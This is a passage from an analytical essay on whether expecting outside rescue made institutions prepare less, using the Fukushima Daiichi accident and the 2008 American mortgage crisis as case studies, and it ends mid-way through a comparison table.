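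The regulators then had several chances to reconsider. In 2002 NISA revealed that TEPCO had falsified inspection records. In response it made safety reviews compulsory every ten years, but it also stopped evaluating the risk studies that utilities had been submitting with them. Its inspectors now confirmed only that a utility had followed its own plan. One NISA official told the Investigation Committee that he had worried about no longer examining the studies, but had thought that a legal requirement would make the reviews more effective.

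In 2008 outside experts who examined a new reactor at Tomari, in northern Japan, advised the Nuclear Safety Commission to include external events in accident planning, but the commission did not pursue the idea. Its chairman at the time, Atsuyuki Suzuki, later explained that nobody planned to build more reactors and that staff were busy reassessing existing ones for earthquakes. Shunsuke Kondo, who had chaired several of the expert groups involved, said that the methods for estimating earthquake risk were good enough to use. He had intended to include external events in the second round of reviews, ten years after the first.

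Few of these officials' explanations for postponing work mention help from anyone else. Nobuaki Terasaka, NISA's director-general, said the reason was political, because officials had assured people living near the plants that the plants were safe, and even supporters of nuclear power objected when officials began to talk about remaining risks. According to the parliamentary commission, the utilities lobbied against compulsory severe-accident measures because new rules might interrupt the running of existing reactors and strengthen lawsuits against the companies.

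The same commission did find signs that each side was leaving responsibility to the other. It wrote that regulators avoided their direct responsibilities by letting operators apply rules voluntarily, and that TEPCO's management style was "based on the government taking final responsibility". There the commission comes closest to saying that TEPCO assumed rescue. But this is the commission's description of the company, and its example was TEPCO's deference to the prime minister's office during the accident. It does not show that TEPCO had earlier spent less on safety because it expected the state to step in.

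Disagreement about the tsunami risk explains more. In 2002 a government earthquake research body warned that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. The Central Disaster Management Council, which decides what public authorities must plan for, left that scenario out in 2006 because no such earthquake was on record off Fukushima and its secretariat wanted strong evidence before creating a legal duty to prepare. Seismologists were also divided, and they generally did not expect a magnitude 9 earthquake there.

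TEPCO still had reasons to worry. Miyasaka cites a newspaper report that TEPCO's senior managers saw an estimate in June 2008, based on the 2002 warning, of a tsunami of 8.4 to 10.2 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. In 2009 an expert asked TEPCO why its safety report had omitted a huge tsunami that struck the region in 869. TEPCO replied that there was little sign of damage and that it considered the event a subject for research. On 3 March 2011 the company was still asking the government to soften its description of the 869 earthquake.

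The parliamentary commission found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. TEPCO argued that such a wave was improbable and that the methods for calculating its probability were uncertain. Neither argument depends on help arriving. These arguments are a better explanation than Guideline 27 of why TEPCO did not build higher defences, although the guideline may have made a blackout seem less serious.

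### How the expected repairs went

When the earthquake struck at 2.46 p.m., the three running reactors shut down automatically. Several lines connected the plant to the grid, but they came from only two source stations, and the earthquake disabled both. A reserve line from a neighbouring utility, Tohoku Electric, could not feed Unit 1 because the sockets did not match. A test connection on any ordinary day could have revealed the mismatch.

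The diesel generators started and ran until the tsunami reached the site about fifty minutes later. The tsunami stopped all of them except an air-cooled generator on higher ground at Unit 6. It also disabled the batteries or their wiring at Units 1, 2 and 4, so those units immediately lost the eight or ten hours of battery power assumed in TEPCO's procedures. Operators at Unit 1 had no training or manual for running the isolation condenser in these conditions, and they could no longer read their instruments.

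The table below combines the parliamentary commission's chronology with TEPCO's *Time series table of restoration process of the offsite power*. The core damage times are TEPCO's computer estimates.

| Event or planning figure | Hours after the tsunami |
|---|---|
| Longest blackout considered in Japanese safety reviews | about 0.5 |
| Core damage begins at Unit 1 | 3 |
| Battery life in the procedures for Units 2 to 4 | 8 |
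| Workers begin pumping fresh water into Unit 1 | 14 |
| Hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 | 24 |
| Core damage begins at Unit 3 | 43 |
| Core damage begins at Unit 2 | 76 |
| Test shows grid power reaching temporary switchgear at the plant | 167 |

Repair crews did respond quickly. They began inspecting the damaged substation at about 3 p.m., and between midnight and 3.35 a.m. they made temporary repairs to a tilted steel structure there. But from about 10 a.m. on 12 March they had to wait, first while workers tried to release pressure from Unit 1 and then because of the explosion. They waited again the next morning while workers vented Units 2 and 3. As a result, the crews removed a loose overhead wire 32 hours after tying it up.

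An explosion at Unit 3 stopped work again on 14 March, and rising radiation at the substation stopped it on 16 March. On 17 March the crews waited from about 9.30 a.m. until after 8 p.m. because of another rescue effort, in which military helicopters dropped water on the reactors.

TEPCO and Tohoku Electric had also sent trucks carrying generators. Damaged and crowded roads slowed them, and the first arrived late on the evening of 11 March, when the core of Unit 1 was already melting. Workers then laid a heavy cable to Unit 2 by hand, which took until the next afternoon. The explosion at Unit 1 damaged the cable soon after they connected it.

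Guideline 27 had assumed that repairs could go ahead regardless of the reactor's condition. At Fukushima, the accident repeatedly forced repair crews to withdraw. Even uninterrupted work would have come too late for Unit 1, because core damage began three hours after the tsunami and the crews' first long wait began about 18 hours after it. Units 2 and 3 had more time, and faster repairs might have saved at least one of them. The parliamentary commission also could not rule out that the earthquake had already caused a small leak of cooling water at Unit 1.

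Even a limited power supply made a large difference at nearby plants. Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres to the south, lost most of its seawater pumps but kept one line to the grid. Its operators could still monitor the reactors and add water, and they restored normal cooling within about three days. Okamoto concludes that a power supply gained them those three days. At a third plant, Tokai Daini, the grid failed and the flood disabled one seawater pump, but two diesel generators kept running. The outside help that mattered most at Tokai Daini came before the disaster, when officials in Ibaraki Prefecture noticed that their flood map showed higher water than the plant's design allowed for and prompted improvements there.

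It was also unclear who was responsible for directing help. An emergency centre near the plant was supposed to link TEPCO with the government, but the earthquake had cut its power too. The prime minister's office contacted the plant directly, and the prime minister flew there, which took up the managers' time. The parliamentary commission blamed the unclear division of roles among the operator, the regulators and the prime minister's office.

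### The American blackout rule

The American rule also assumed that power would return. The NRC's *Station Blackout* (1988), a guide to complying with the rule, explains that each plant must be able to keep its core cool through a blackout of a specified length. This was between 2 and 16 hours, depending on how many spare generators the plant had, how reliable they were, how often the plant was likely to lose grid power, and how long that power would probably take to return.

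American plants therefore had to estimate how soon help would come, whereas Japanese plants could assume prompt repair under Guideline 27. The NRC also told plants to write procedures for restoring power and for using nearby sources such as portable generators. But the NRC based its estimates on experience, and in the few complete blackouts until then, power had soon returned without serious consequences. The rule accounted for snow, hurricanes and tornadoes but, according to the Investigation Committee, not earthquakes or floods.

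A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let *f* be the yearly chance of losing the grid, *q* the chance that every generator then fails, and *R*(*t*) the chance that power is still off after *t* hours. If these are independent, a plant that can cope for *t* hours has a yearly chance of core damage of about

*f* × *q* × *R*(*t*).

Suppose a plant loses grid power once every ten years, and nine times out of ten the power returns within four hours. The plant has two backup generators, and each works 95 percent of the time, the lower of the NRC's two minimum targets. If its batteries last four hours, its yearly chance of core damage is 0.1 × 0.05<sup>2</sup> × 0.1, or 1 in 40,000.

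A tsunami can cause a common-mode failure by cutting the grid, flooding both generators and delaying repairs for days. TEPCO had estimated a yearly chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a tsunami would exceed the height Fukushima Daiichi was designed for, and had concluded that the risk was not high. If every such tsunami had these effects, tsunamis would cause core damage four times as often as the ordinary blackouts in the example, and doubling the battery life would hardly help.

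Adopting the American rule would therefore probably not have saved Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO's study had found that the rule would require four hours, and the plant already had eight on paper. A more relevant American measure came after the attacks of September 2001, when the NRC secretly ordered plants to prepare equipment and staff to keep reactors cool even after an explosion or fire had destroyed large areas of the site. The order did not require plants to predict what would cause the damage.

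NISA officials visited NRC in 2006 and 2008 to learn about protection against aircraft crashes. Akira Fukushima, a senior NISA official, recalled that NRC would brief them only if they took no notes and made no recording. NISA later asked for the text of the order, and NRC refused. The parliamentary commission thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed these measures on and TEPCO had adopted them. NISA staff told the Investigation Committee that they had thought a terrorist attack less likely in Japan than in the United States, and that they would have needed a system for protecting secrets before involving the utilities.

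### What Japan required afterwards

In 2012 Japan replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which changed the rules on outside help. The NRA's *Outline of New Regulatory Requirements For Light Water Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) requires a plant to be able to manage a severe accident for seven days with what it has on site. The plant must also agree a support plan with outside organisations, and equipment stored elsewhere must be available by the sixth day.

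This amounts to checking a rescuer before relying on it, and being able to survive until it arrives. Other requirements correspond closely to what went wrong in 2011. Plants must have:

- batteries that can supply essential equipment for 24 hours
- mobile power sources, stored in separate places that an earthquake or tsunami is unlikely to reach
- standard connectors, at several points around the site
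- clear access routes and vehicles for removing debris
- staff who have practised at night, in bad weather and for high radiation, and who can handle severe accidents at every reactor at once

Seven days leaves little margin. At Fukushima Daiichi, grid power reached the temporary switchgear about an hour before the end of the seventh day. A plant that meets the new rules should do better, because its own mobile generators could keep the reactors cool and prevent the explosions and radiation that delayed the repairs. It is less certain that outside support would arrive by the sixth day. The 2011 earthquake affected 14 reactors at four plants, and organisations that had promised help to all of them might have run short, as transport companies did when several American hospitals called them during a hurricane.

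### Limits on liability

An operator might also prepare less because it will not have to pay for all the damage. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear operators owe the public after an accident. Each operator buys private insurance. If the damage exceeds that coverage, every operator in the country contributes up to a fixed amount for each of its reactors. Once that money runs out, the operators owe nothing more under the act, and Congress decides what to do about the rest.

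In theory, this weakens safety. Suppose an improvement costs $2 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by 1 in 10,000. It is worth $10 million a year to society. But if the operator can lose at most $1 billion, the improvement is worth only $100,000 a year to the operator, so the operator will not pay for it voluntarily.

But the limit covers only what the operator owes other people, and an accident also destroys its reactor. If that loss comes to another $5 billion, the improvement is worth $600,000 to the operator. Removing the limit would not close the gap either, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A firm with $10 billion in assets and no limit on its liability would value the improvement at no more than $1 million, half its cost. Regulators therefore have to require the improvement whether or not liability is limited.

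Direct evidence that the act affects safety is hard to find, because commercial nuclear power in the United States grew up under it and there are no comparable American plants without it. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which one reactor partly melted but released little radiation, shows that owners still have something to lose. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion, many times what insurers paid to the public. In Japan, the law set no upper limit on what TEPCO owed, yet the company still left Fukushima Daiichi exposed. When TEPCO could not pay, the state provided the money and took control of the company. This shows that unlimited liability is not enough to ensure that an owner protects its plant, though one case cannot show that a limit makes no difference.

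American operators that rely on the act usually understand it correctly, so any extra risk they take is moral hazard rather than assumed rescue.

### When firms expect to suffer for one another's failures

After Three Mile Island, American utilities feared that another accident at any plant would turn the public and the government against all of them. Later in 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The title of Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes their position. A well-run utility could lose its business because of a badly run one and could not expect anyone to rescue it.

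INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many on loan from other utilities, to examine how a plant operates. It rates each plant and shares the ratings privately with the industry's chief executives, so a chief executive whose plant does badly has to face peers who know its rating. The insurer that covers damage to the plants also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

This system addresses a problem in Cheng's model of people who check the same thing. They slacken because each counts on the others, even though all of them suffer the full punishment after a crash. Sharing the consequences of an accident would therefore not have been enough to make utilities careful. INPO also let utilities see each other's effort. In Cymek's monitoring experiment, a similar measure, individual feedback, stopped people from slackening.

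INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to act, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees argued that INPO's influence depended partly on the knowledge that the NRC could step in. American plants became more reliable after 1979, but the NRC also tightened its rules in those years, so it is difficult to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

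Japanese utilities were also vulnerable to one another's accidents. By May 2012, after Fukushima, every reactor in the country had shut down. But before the accident, the utilities' joint body, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, had lobbied regulators to delay severe-accident rules. Firms that will all suffer from one accident can respond by policing one another or by jointly resisting the regulator, and resisting costs less until the accident happens. The parliamentary commission recommended that Japanese operators set up a system to monitor one another's safety, and that parliament appoint a separate authority with the right to inspect them all.

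## Relying on others to bear the loss in American mortgage finance

American house prices rose steeply until 2006 and then fell. Millions of borrowers stopped paying their mortgages, securities backed by those mortgages lost much of their value, and in 2008 several of the country's largest financial firms failed or survived only with public money.

The nuclear utilities that founded INPO expected to suffer for one another's accidents. Many mortgage firms had less reason to worry about the loans they made, packaged or graded, because someone else would own them by the time a borrower defaulted. If the firms took less care as a result, that was moral hazard when they were right about who would bear the loss, and assumed rescue when they had not checked.

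### The path of one loan

Suppose a family with a poor credit record borrowed $200,000 to buy a house in 2006, using what lenders called a subprime loan. A broker found them a lender for a fee. The lender made the loan, then sold it to an investment bank, which pooled it with thousands of others and sold investors securities that paid them from the borrowers' monthly payments. Bankers call this securitisation. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) reports that the value of new subprime securities rose from 46 percent of the value of new subprime loans in 2001 to 75 percent in 2006. This ratio roughly measures the share of loans that lenders sold.

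The bank divided the securities from each pool into slices called tranches. Losses fell on the lowest tranche first and reached the highest only after wiping out all the tranches below it. Rating agencies graded each tranche by its risk. On some securities, a bond insurer also promised to make the payments if the pool could not.

| Party | Whom it could expect to catch a bad loan | What it could lose if the loan failed |
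|---|---|---|
| Broker | The lender | Nothing directly, once it had its fee |
| Lender | The investment bank | The cost of buying the loan back, if it had misdescribed it |
| Investment bank | The lender, and contractors hired to examine loans | Its reputation, and the value of any securities it still held |
| Rating agency | The lender and the bank, which supplied the data | Its reputation |
| Bond insurer | The rating agency | Payments on the tranches it insured |
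| Investor | The rating agency, or an asset manager | Its money |

On paper, there were several layers of protection. In *Ten Years of Evidence*, a review of research on the crisis, Griffin (2020) adds appraisers, auditors and others to the list of checkers. But he points out that the investment bank paid nearly all of them, directly or indirectly, and that they needed its future business.

The lender's promise to buy back misdescribed loans gave the bank some protection, but only if the lender could afford to keep it. New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007 after early defaults led to more buyback claims than it could pay. The hospitals' contracts with transport companies had the same weakness.

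Ashcraft and Schuermann argue that when asset managers did not examine securities themselves, investment banks had less reason to examine the underlying loans. Mortgage securities paid more interest than corporate bonds with the same rating, which should have suggested to managers that the securities were riskier. But many managers worked under rules that treated the two ratings as equivalent, and they could earn more for their clients by buying the mortgage securities.

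Banks combined low tranches from many pools into new securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). The agencies' ratings depended on models that treated defaults among these tranches as almost unrelated, with an average correlation of about 0.01, according to research that Griffin cites.

An invented example shows how much correlation between failures matters. A CDO holds 100 tranches, each with a 5 percent chance of failing, and its top tranche loses money only if more than 20 of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 4 percent chance that house prices fall across the country, in which case each tranche has a 50 percent chance of failing. If the chance is about 3 percent otherwise, each tranche still fails 5 percent of the time overall, but the CDO's top tranche now has about a 4 percent chance of losing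 money. By comparison, about 1 in 1,000 of the highest-rated company bonds default within five years. Spreading money across many pools does little to protect against a common-mode failure such as a national fall in house prices.

Griffin thinks much of the trouble came from fraud rather than misplaced trust. In one study he reviews, he and a colleague found that 48.8 percent of loans in private mortgage securities had an inflated appraisal, an undisclosed second mortgage or a false claim that the owner would live in the house. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, found that Clayton Holdings, one of the contractors that banks hired to check loans, failed 28 percent of the loans it reviewed in 2006 and the first half of 2007, and that banks accepted 39 percent of the failed loans anyway.

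A bank that knowingly accepts a bad loan profits only if nobody catches it, so the bank is not assuming that someone else will. Griffin has a stake in this argument because he owns a firm in litigation with banks over mortgage fraud. However, banks acknowledged such conduct in settlements with the Justice Department.

Investors fit the idea of assumed rescue better. The prices they paid did not reflect the misreporting, so most of them probably did not know about it. Pension funds and insurers chose securities mainly by their ratings, without seeing the contractors' reports. They expected the rating agencies to have checked the risk, did less checking themselves and did not find out how good the agencies' work was.

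### Whether lenders checked less because they could sell

A lender that will soon sell a loan has less reason to find out whether the borrower's job is secure. But careless lending and securitisation could have grown together for another reason, such as rising house prices. To tell these explanations apart, researchers needed to compare similar borrowers whose loans were not equally easy to sell.

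*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007; published in a journal in 2010) compared borrowers just above and just below a FICO score of 620. American lenders use this score, which summarises credit history on a scale from 400 to 900. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest buyers of American mortgages, advised caution below 620, and the researchers argued that private investors had adopted the same cutoff. A borrower with a score of 621 is hardly a better risk than one with 619, but a lender could expect to sell the loan to the first borrower more easily.

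The study covered more than a million home loans made between 2001 and 2006 and then securitised. It focused on low-documentation loans, where borrowers gave little or no proof of income, because the lender had to work to learn about those borrowers. There were about twice as many of these loans just above 620 as just below. The loans above the line should have been slightly safer, yet their default rate was roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher, a gap equal to 10 to 25 percent of the average rate of 5 percent.

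Interest rates and down payments were almost the same on both sides of the line, so the researchers concluded that lenders had screened borrowers above it less carefully. Data on fully documented loans supported this conclusion. The number of these loans doubled at a different cutoff, 600, but their default rate did not change there, perhaps because the paperwork left less for a careful lender to discover.

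In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman objected that lenders had their own reason to treat a credit score of 620 as a dividing line. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told lenders to examine borrowers below certain scores more closely, and the rule had spread through lenders' software. If lenders were following this rule, they would be less careful above 620 whether or not those loans were easier to sell.

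The earlier study could not rule this out, because its main data contained only loans that lenders had sold. If lenders made 100 loans just below 620 and sold 80 of them, and made 200 just above it and sold 160, the number of loans sold would double, but the chance of selling any one loan would be 80 percent on both sides. Using data that included loans lenders had kept, Bubb and Kaufman found that the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share sold did not.

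The two sides also disagreed about laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey. Keys and colleagues thought these laws made loans harder to sell, and found that the jump in loan numbers at 620 shrank under strict enforcement and returned after repeal. Bubb and Kaufman replied that the laws were mainly meant to prevent defaults directly, and found that the laws had no effect on the share of loans sold.

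Keys and colleagues then said that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one supplying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other private securitisers. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18 percent of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found the same pattern among "jumbo" loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy.

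Keys, Seru and Vig's *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012) used data on both sold and retained loans and again found that securitisation had affected screening of low-documentation subprime borrowers. Bubb and Kaufman still concluded in the final version of their paper, published in 2014, that the cutoffs could not be used to measure moral hazard.

Their objection is strong, because the comparison works only if loans become easier to sell at 620. It suggests that large buyers could make lenders follow a screening rule, though it does not show that lenders screened carefully. Selling loans was also an old practice. By Bubb and Kaufman's figures, 65.3 percent of new American mortgage lending was securitised in 1993 and 67.6 percent in 2006.

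Even taken at face value, the 620 result leaves much of the rise in defaults unexplained. Among the low-documentation loans that Keys and colleagues studied, the average default rate in roughly the first year doubled from 7.8 percent for loans made in 2005 to 15.5 percent for loans made in 2006. Yet the share of subprime loans sold rose only from 74 to 75 percent by Ashcraft and Schuermann's measure. Something else must have caused most of the increase in defaults, and house prices stopped rising in 2006.

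### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the implicit guarantee

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, package them into securities and promise to pay investors if borrowers default. Before 2008 both were shareholder-owned companies with charters from Congress. No law required the government to pay their debts, and their securities carried a statement that the government did not guarantee them. Many investors still believed the government would pay, a belief known as the implicit guarantee.

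That belief lowered the two firms' borrowing costs. In 2001 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that they paid about 0.4 of a percentage point less on their debt than comparable private companies, a saving of $4 billion a year on $1 trillion of debt. The office valued the federal subsidy to the two firms and the Federal Home Loan Banks, a related group of lenders, at $13.6 billion for 2000, and thought that about half of it reached home buyers through cheaper mortgages. Wayne Passmore, an economist at the Federal Reserve, later estimated that the two firms lowered home buyers' rates by about 0.07 of a percentage point, which would leave more of the benefit with shareholders.

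The firms had little capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. The law required them to hold capital equal to 2.5 percent of the assets they owned and 0.45 percent of the mortgages they only guaranteed. If 1 percent of guaranteed borrowers defaulted and the firms lost 45 percent of each loan, the losses would use up all the capital required for the guarantees. Banks had to hold 4 percent against ordinary mortgages they kept. By the end of 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the two firms owned or guaranteed $75 of mortgages for every dollar of capital.

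Congress set these minimums, so the firms' managers were following the law. But lenders who feared losing their money would probably have demanded that the firms hold more capital or charged them higher interest, and the implicit guarantee gave lenders less reason to do so.

In September 2008 the firms' regulator took control of both under conservatorship, and the Treasury promised to cover their losses. The firms eventually drew about $191 billion. By 2019 they had paid the Treasury about $301 billion in dividends, so the government has received more cash than it paid out. The rescue still was not free, because in 2008 taxpayers took on a risk that private investors would not accept on the same terms.

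Shareholders lost nearly everything, but the creditors were right about what the government would do, even though they had no written promise. The creditors would have acted the same way had they known the outcome, so the guarantee produced moral hazard on their part rather than under-preparedness.

Both firms were still in conservatorship in late 2026. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration expected to address their ownership in 2027 or 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*. His priority was to keep mortgage rates from rising relative to rates on government debt, which would be difficult if investors began to doubt the government's backing.

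The Treasury also holds a claim on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that ranks ahead of ordinary shareholders. The investor Michael Burry put it at about $388 billion (Financial Express, *Michael Burry shifts Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac bets*, 2026). In November the firms' shares fell more than 20 percent after Democrats won control of Congress, which analysts thought could make an exit from conservatorship less likely (Reuters, *Fannie Mae et Freddie Mac s'effondrent alors que la « vague bleue » déferle*). Later that month, Pascus wrote that the effort to free the firms from government control had collapsed (*How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae*, 2026).

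### Why a government may be unable to refuse

The creditors of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were betting that paying them would be the government's best option. The economist James Buchanan called this kind of situation the Samaritan's dilemma. The table illustrates it with invented numbers for a large mortgage firm. Each pair shows the firm's gain or loss if house prices fall, followed by the government's.

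| | Government rescues | Government refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is cautious | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Firm takes the risk | 4, −3 | −5, −10 |

If the firm believed that the government would refuse to rescue it, it would be cautious, because gaining 2 is better than losing 5. The government would then lose nothing. But once the firm has taken the risk and failed, the government loses 3 by rescuing it and 10 by refusing, so it rescues. A firm that foresees this takes the risk and gains 4. Announcing a no-rescue policy does not help, because everyone can see that the government would be better off breaking it. Buchanan suggested that a helper might hand the decision to an agent with firm instructions, so that the helper could no longer give in.

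Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole (2012) extended the problem to many firms in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*. Some forms of rescue, such as cutting interest rates, help every firm in trouble but also harm the wider economy. A government will use them only if enough firms would otherwise fail, so a firm's safety depends on how many others have taken the same risk.

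Suppose ten firms have the payoffs above. A general rescue costs the government 12, however many firms need it, while each failure costs 3. Four failures would cost the same as a rescue, so the government steps in only if at least five firms are failing. A firm that gambles alone gets no help and loses 5. But if at least four others are gambling, a firm that joins them is sure to be rescued and gains 4, compared with 2 if it is cautious. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which all ten firms are cautious and one in which all ten gamble.

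The model could explain why so many financial firms bought similar mortgage securities before 2008. But competition, shared ratings or shared optimism would also have led them to do so, even if they did not expect a rescue.

Firms in both models predict the government's decision correctly. That was harder in 2008, when the government treated two similar banks very differently.

### Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers

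In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns ran out of money within days when lenders refused to renew its short-term loans. The Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy it by financing about $29 billion of Bear's assets. Creditors received full payment. Shareholders eventually got about $10 a share for stock that had sold for more than $170 in early 2007.

Six months later the government looked for a buyer for Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, but would not put in public money. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had promised to cover losses on mortgage CDOs. Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, later testified that the Fed could not legally have saved Lehman because the firm lacked enough collateral for a loan.

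The Bear Stearns rescue cannot have encouraged the worst mortgage lending, because most of that lending had stopped by 2008. Anyone who expected a rescue earlier had to rely on older cases. In 1984, for example, regulators had protected all the depositors and creditors of Continental Illinois, a large commercial bank. But Bear Stearns and Lehman were investment banks, so that precedent was a weak guide to how the government would treat them.

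The rescue may have led Lehman's creditors to expect that the government would save Lehman too. The price of insuring Lehman's debt against default fell afterwards, which is consistent with that expectation. But the Federal Reserve had begun lending directly to investment banks that week. This made Lehman less likely to run out of cash, which would have lowered the price even if nobody expected a bailout.

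The panic after Lehman failed also suggests that many creditors had expected some kind of rescue. The Reserve Primary Fund, which investors treated as almost as safe as a bank account, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. When it could no longer pay its investors in full, people rushed to withdraw money from similar funds. Lehman's creditors are the closest example of assumed rescue in the strict sense, although the evidence for what they believed is indirect. Some may have thought that Lehman was sound, or that a private buyer would appear.

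Lehman's managers did not act as if they were certain of public money. They raised $6 billion from investors in June 2008 and looked for a partner or buyer. They also had reason to fear a rescue like the one at Bear Stearns, which saved the creditors but cost shareholders most of their money. But top executives at both banks could gain from risk even if nobody rescued their firms. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann calculated in 2010 that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman about $1 billion.

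### The belief that house prices would not fall

If house prices keep rising, a bank has little need for others to bear its losses, because a borrower who cannot pay can sell the house for more than the debt or take out a larger loan. Even badly checked mortgages can look safe in such a market, and lenders may have made them because they expected prices to keep rising.

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) studied the homes that people in mortgage finance bought for themselves, to find out what those people believed about the housing market. A manager might sell dubious securities to earn a bonus, or because the firm's creditors expected a bailout, but no one would cover the manager's loss on a holiday house.

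The researchers picked 400 people, mostly mid-level managers, from the attendee list of a securitisation conference in Las Vegas in early 2006. They used public records to compare these managers' home purchases and sales with those of 400 lawyers and 400 financial analysts who did not work on housing. If the managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes, or at least avoided buying more, between 2004 and 2006.

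The managers bought second homes and moved to more expensive ones, particularly in southern California, where the boom was stronger than in New York. Prices in Los Angeles rose by more than 170 percent from 2000 to 2006 and then fell by more than 40 percent. The managers' housing investments performed significantly worse than those of the other two groups. Between 2007 and 2009, they sold many of the homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last.

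The managers were not subprime borrowers, so their purchases do not show what they thought about subprime loans. They might also have made investments that would gain if house prices fell, though these were costly and hard to arrange. Pay could have shaped their beliefs too, since people readily believe in a business that makes them rich. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat beliefs and incentives as causes that can reinforce each other.

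In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen (2012) made a broader case for mistaken beliefs as the explanation. They argued that lenders and investors knew subprime loans would do badly if house prices fell, but thought a fall was unlikely. Their evidence included an August 2005 forecast by Lehman analysts of losses on a pool of subprime loans.

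| House prices | Probability, according to the analysts | Predicted loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Rise by 11 percent a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise by 8 percent a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Growth slows to 5 percent a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Stay flat for three years, then rise by 5 percent a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall by 5 percent a year for three years, then rise by 5 percent a year | 5% | 17.1% |

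These probabilities give an expected loss of about 6 percent. If the analysts had given the last scenario a 50 percent chance and reduced the others in proportion, the expected loss would have been about 11 percent. They could have nearly doubled their estimate without learning anything new about the borrowers or who would bear the loss.

Foote and colleagues also pointed out that people inside the industry lost heavily. Bear Stearns and Lehman held large amounts of mortgage debt when they failed, whereas a firm that was just passing bad loans to outsiders should have kept as few as possible. AIG's position was similar. Joseph Cassano, who was involved with the unit that had insured mortgage CDOs, was not counting on a rescuer, because he saw no danger. In August 2007 he said he could not see any realistic scenario in which the unit would lose a single dollar on the CDOs.

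This account fits poorly with Griffin's evidence that banks misdescribed the loans to investors even after reading their contractors' reports. But a banker could know that a borrower had lied about his income and still expect the rising value of the house to cover the debt. The fraud would then have seemed almost harmless until prices fell.

Mistaken beliefs explain the timing and the insiders' losses better than expected bailouts do, but they explain less well why Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could borrow so cheaply with so little capital, or why pension fund managers bought complex securities based on a rating.

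### What the official inquiry concluded

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission could not agree on what caused the crisis. Its six Democratic appointees supported the 2011 report, while its four Republican appointees dissented in two separate statements.

The majority concluded that the crisis had been avoidable. It blamed weak regulation, reckless management, heavy borrowing and widespread failures of accountability, and said that the rating agencies had been essential to the collapse. It also found that people had ignored clear warnings. This is hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' findings, although warnings about bad loans may not have convinced people that house prices would fall nationwide. The majority thought that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause.

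Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas thought that this account put too much blame on American regulation, because several European countries with different rules had also had housing bubbles. They listed ten causes, including a worldwide supply of cheap credit, faulty credit ratings and similar bets on housing by many large firms with little capital. Farhi and Tirole's model would predict such similar bets, but the three dissenters did not make expected bailouts their main explanation.

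Peter Wallison, in a separate dissent, mainly blamed government housing policy, especially the targets that required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy mortgages made to people on lower incomes. He counted 27 million subprime and other risky loans, about half of all American mortgages. His explanation depends more on those targets than on the implicit guarantee, although the guarantee helped the firms pay for the loans.

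In the majority's data, the firms with the strongest government backing did not have the worst loans. Among borrowers with credit scores below 660, 6.2 percent of mortgages that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed were seriously overdue at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3 percent of those in private securities, which had no government guarantee. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still failed, because they had so little capital that even a much lower default rate exhausted it.

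## How much of the failures the assumption explains

In each of the three cases, an institution expected help that came too late, was useless or reached only some of those counting on it. But the expectation may not have made anyone prepare less. The table compares the evidence.

| | Aviation security before September 2001 | Japanese nuclear power before Fukushima | American mortgage finance before 2008 |
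|---|---|---|---|
| Expected rescuer | The FBI, to warn of plots; police and soldiers, to end hijackings on the ground | Crews repairing the grid or the generators, mostly from the utilities themselves | Rating agencies, to identify risky securities; the government, to pay creditors |
| Had it agreed? | Yes | Repairs were the utilities' job, but nobody had promised to finish them quickly after a disaster | The agencies sold ratings; the government had made no promise in law |
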